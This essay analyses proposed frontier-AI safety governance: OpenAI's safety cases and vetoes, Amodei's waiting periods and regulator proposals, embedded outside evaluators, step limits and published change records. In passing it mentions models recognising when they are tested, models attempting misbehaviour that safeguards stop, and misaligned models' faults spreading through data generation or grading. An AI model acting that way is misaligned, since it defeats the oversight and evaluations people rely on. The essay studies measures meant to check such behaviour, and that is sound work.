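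In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), reports that several senior managers, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace what a misaligned model was used for, such as generating data or grading other models, because a fault in one step can otherwise spread to the next.

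The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would set thresholds that block a run, track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can edit. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the internal use or release of models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI acknowledged that this slowed its releases.

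Three managers with vetoes are more likely to stop a fatal flaw than one, especially if they judge independently. If each has an even chance of spotting the flaw and they judge independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they read the same document, trust the same tests and want the same launch, they may miss it nearly half the time. Mowshowitz would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff so that it doesn't rest with one level of management. He also wants a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. A similar rule would have made a difference at NASA, which treated the fact that a backup seal had held as a reason to keep flying.

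Most developers' safety arguments so far have rested on what their models cannot do. In the talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), warns that these arguments are getting harder to make. METR spent months designing research tasks that take an expert a full working day, and models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Once models pass all the tests, a safety case has to show that the developer can control a dangerous model, which is harder to support.

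A safety case can also become paperwork for a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years without disaster, rather than making the argument they were supposed to make. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks new rules for AI companies are not enough without the kind of culture and backup systems found in nuclear plants and busy airports.

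### Giving outsiders the decision

In OpenAI's proposal, only people who work for OpenAI have a veto. If an outsider decides instead, the company can't conclude on its own that a model falls short of a threshold, or rewrite the threshold when a model meets it.

In his first essay on pacing, in September 2026, Amodei asked companies to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes their job as checking whether a company follows its stated safety practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess how it trains its models. The evaluators could tell the public that a company had passed its threshold, but they could not stop the company.

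In his November essay, Amodei proposes adding that power. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he wants government agencies or licensed private testers to examine models, and a regulator that could ban a release. The law would also either limit the computing power companies use to make AI more capable, or forbid them to train or deploy models above a certain level without suitable safeguards. He prefers the second option, with a government agency setting the thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, so the rules would cover steps that customers never see.

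No law in force gives officials the power to block a training run. California's act on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market, but that power doesn't cover models still in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for both laws, covers models the company has released and only some of the risks from those it uses internally.

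Governments have other powers, though. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The order shows that a government can act quickly, but officials cited national security concerns without defining them, which gives developers no threshold to plan around. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until outsiders approved its safeguards.

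Embedded evaluation came under strain within weeks. Altman had matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-like access, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners but says that the access falls far short of the pledge:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
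- METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in one large training run, which is narrower than the broad survey it had proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that stay inside the company.
- Goodfire studies the models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the main purpose of the original idea. Apollo is at least allowed to say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and OpenAI is not allowed to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired see the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the pilots will lead to something broader, and they might. But here too, a commitment shrank through terms that each looked like a practical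 detail.

A regulator can also weaken, as the FAA did when it left much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, or end up serving the companies it regulates. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of stoking fear to write rules that suit it. UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, while the argument over AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. Mowshowitz worries more that required risk reports wouldn't restrain companies. A company could follow only the letter of the law, he says, and Anthropic already keeps one framework for California's law and another for its own use.

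### Waiting before the next step

After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the industry, which the regulator could extend considerably.

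Waiting between steps keeps people from counting a step as safe before its harm has had time to appear. In March 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental drug called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers, about ten minutes apart. By the time the first became seriously ill, all six had received it, and all six ended up in intensive care. An expert group later advised leaving time between volunteers in the first human trials of risky drugs.

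Another reason with AI is that each model can help build the next. Suppose a model takes 180 days to build its successor, each later model takes two thirds as long as the one before it, and all development stops during the wait.

| Waiting period | Days to the first successor | Days from the ninth to the tenth | Days to all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 5 | 531 |
| 14 days | 194 | 19 | 671 |
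| 60 days | 240 | 65 | 1,131 |
| 90 days | 270 | 95 | 1,431 |

The 14-day wait lengthens the first cycle by only 8% but makes the last one four times as long, so it slows progress most when AI is improving itself fastest. Amodei compares waiting periods to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. The real effect would be smaller than in the table, since researchers can keep working with older models while they wait.

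Two weeks is also short for an outside review. METR's study of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, which is less than 90 days but more than 60, and Apollo's work at OpenAI will take four months. Amodei calls the 14-day period an experiment and says it may get longer. For now, it mainly prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

The rule is most likely to weaken through its exemption for safety work. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety research and capabilities research, and many projects serve both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher. The industry rule would apply only to a significantly more powerful model, so a company could train a series of models, each not quite significantly more powerful than the last. Comparing each new model with the last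 one that had completed a full wait would prevent this.

### Smaller steps and a record of changes

Limiting the size of each step makes it more likely that experience with one model will carry over to the next, which is why OpenAI's smaller training runs in August came before its largest.

But the one-more-step argument also relies on steps being small. If each run may use twice the computing power of the last, ten doublings take a company to 1,024 times its starting level. A step limit therefore needs a waiting period to control the pace and a fixed baseline to control the total. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months to catch other improvements. The policy counted increases from the previous test, so small ones would eventually add up and trigger another. A 2024 revision lengthened the three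 months to six.

A reader who saw only the 2024 version would not know that the interval had doubled. A published record of changes would show the old wording, the new wording, the date and the reason. A company could still rewrite a threshold, but readers could see how far it had moved in total. Five revisions that each loosen a limit by 10% loosen it by 61% in total, though each may look like a minor correction. California's act already requires large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, with a justification.

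Outsiders keep records too. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, logged an edit to the web page for OpenAI's governance framework on 9 September and found that only the formatting and related links had changed. Such entries are useful because they rule out a change in substance, but a long list of them can make an important change hard to find. A record of the text also misses changes in how a company applies it. If Ostrey's staff began to treat "most of the stages, though not reliably" as falling short of its threshold, the threshold's wording would stay the same. The record should therefore include each decision that a model had not reached a threshold, and the test results behind it.

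Frequent revision is not itself a bad sign. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends early, loosely justified commitments as first versions that companies can improve with use. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions they list. Critics need a record of the changes to judge this. A company could also adopt a rule that tighter thresholds take effect immediately and looser ones only after three months, so that it could not relax a limit for a model it was about to release.

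### Cost, rivals and risks nobody can measure

All these rules have drawbacks. Amodei himself speaks of "costly delays", as Scripps News reports. The burden is heaviest for small companies. Painter says that fewer than 30 people can be enough to reach the frontier, and that such a company might have to stop all its other work to meet the strictest security requirements. He proposes making good security cheaper. He has also seen safety frameworks act as the "forcing function" that Anthropic described, and safeguards built early shorten the eventual pause. A company with 30 employees would still bear a burden, but a dangerous model is no safer because a small company built it.

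Companies that follow the rules may also lose ground to those that don't. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Anthropic announced its waiting period. A law would bind both companies. It would also ease the fear that an agreement between competitors breaks antitrust law. Amodei gives that fear as one reason some kinds of coordination need government support. OpenAI has also asked for mandatory national rules, and Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company will back state laws until Congress acts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body for early 2027, but its members could presumably leave.

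An American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei would respond by restricting chip exports and protecting models from theft, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. Another response is an emergency escape clause like the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy, an idea that Painter says METR worked on. This is weak because the developer who wants to continue decides whether there is an emergency. A regulator could decide instead.

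The hardest objection is that nobody can measure the risk. Karnofsky notes that nuclear operators regularly carry out extensive risk assessments, but that research could easily take decades to mature enough to support the same for AI. This is a serious problem for a risk budget, which depends on accurate estimates. It matters less for a waiting period, an outside inspection or a record of changes, because none of these requires anyone to estimate the probability of disaster.

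Whether safety cases can keep small steps from adding up depends on who should bear the uncertainty. OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A regulator would in effect be ordering a pause if it insisted on that rigour today, but it would again be relying on developers' judgment if it accepted whatever they could manage. It could instead ask for stronger evidence the further a model's abilities were from a fixed baseline. Ostrey's sixth model might then pass on evidence that would be too weak for its tenth, even if each model was only slightly more capable than the one before.
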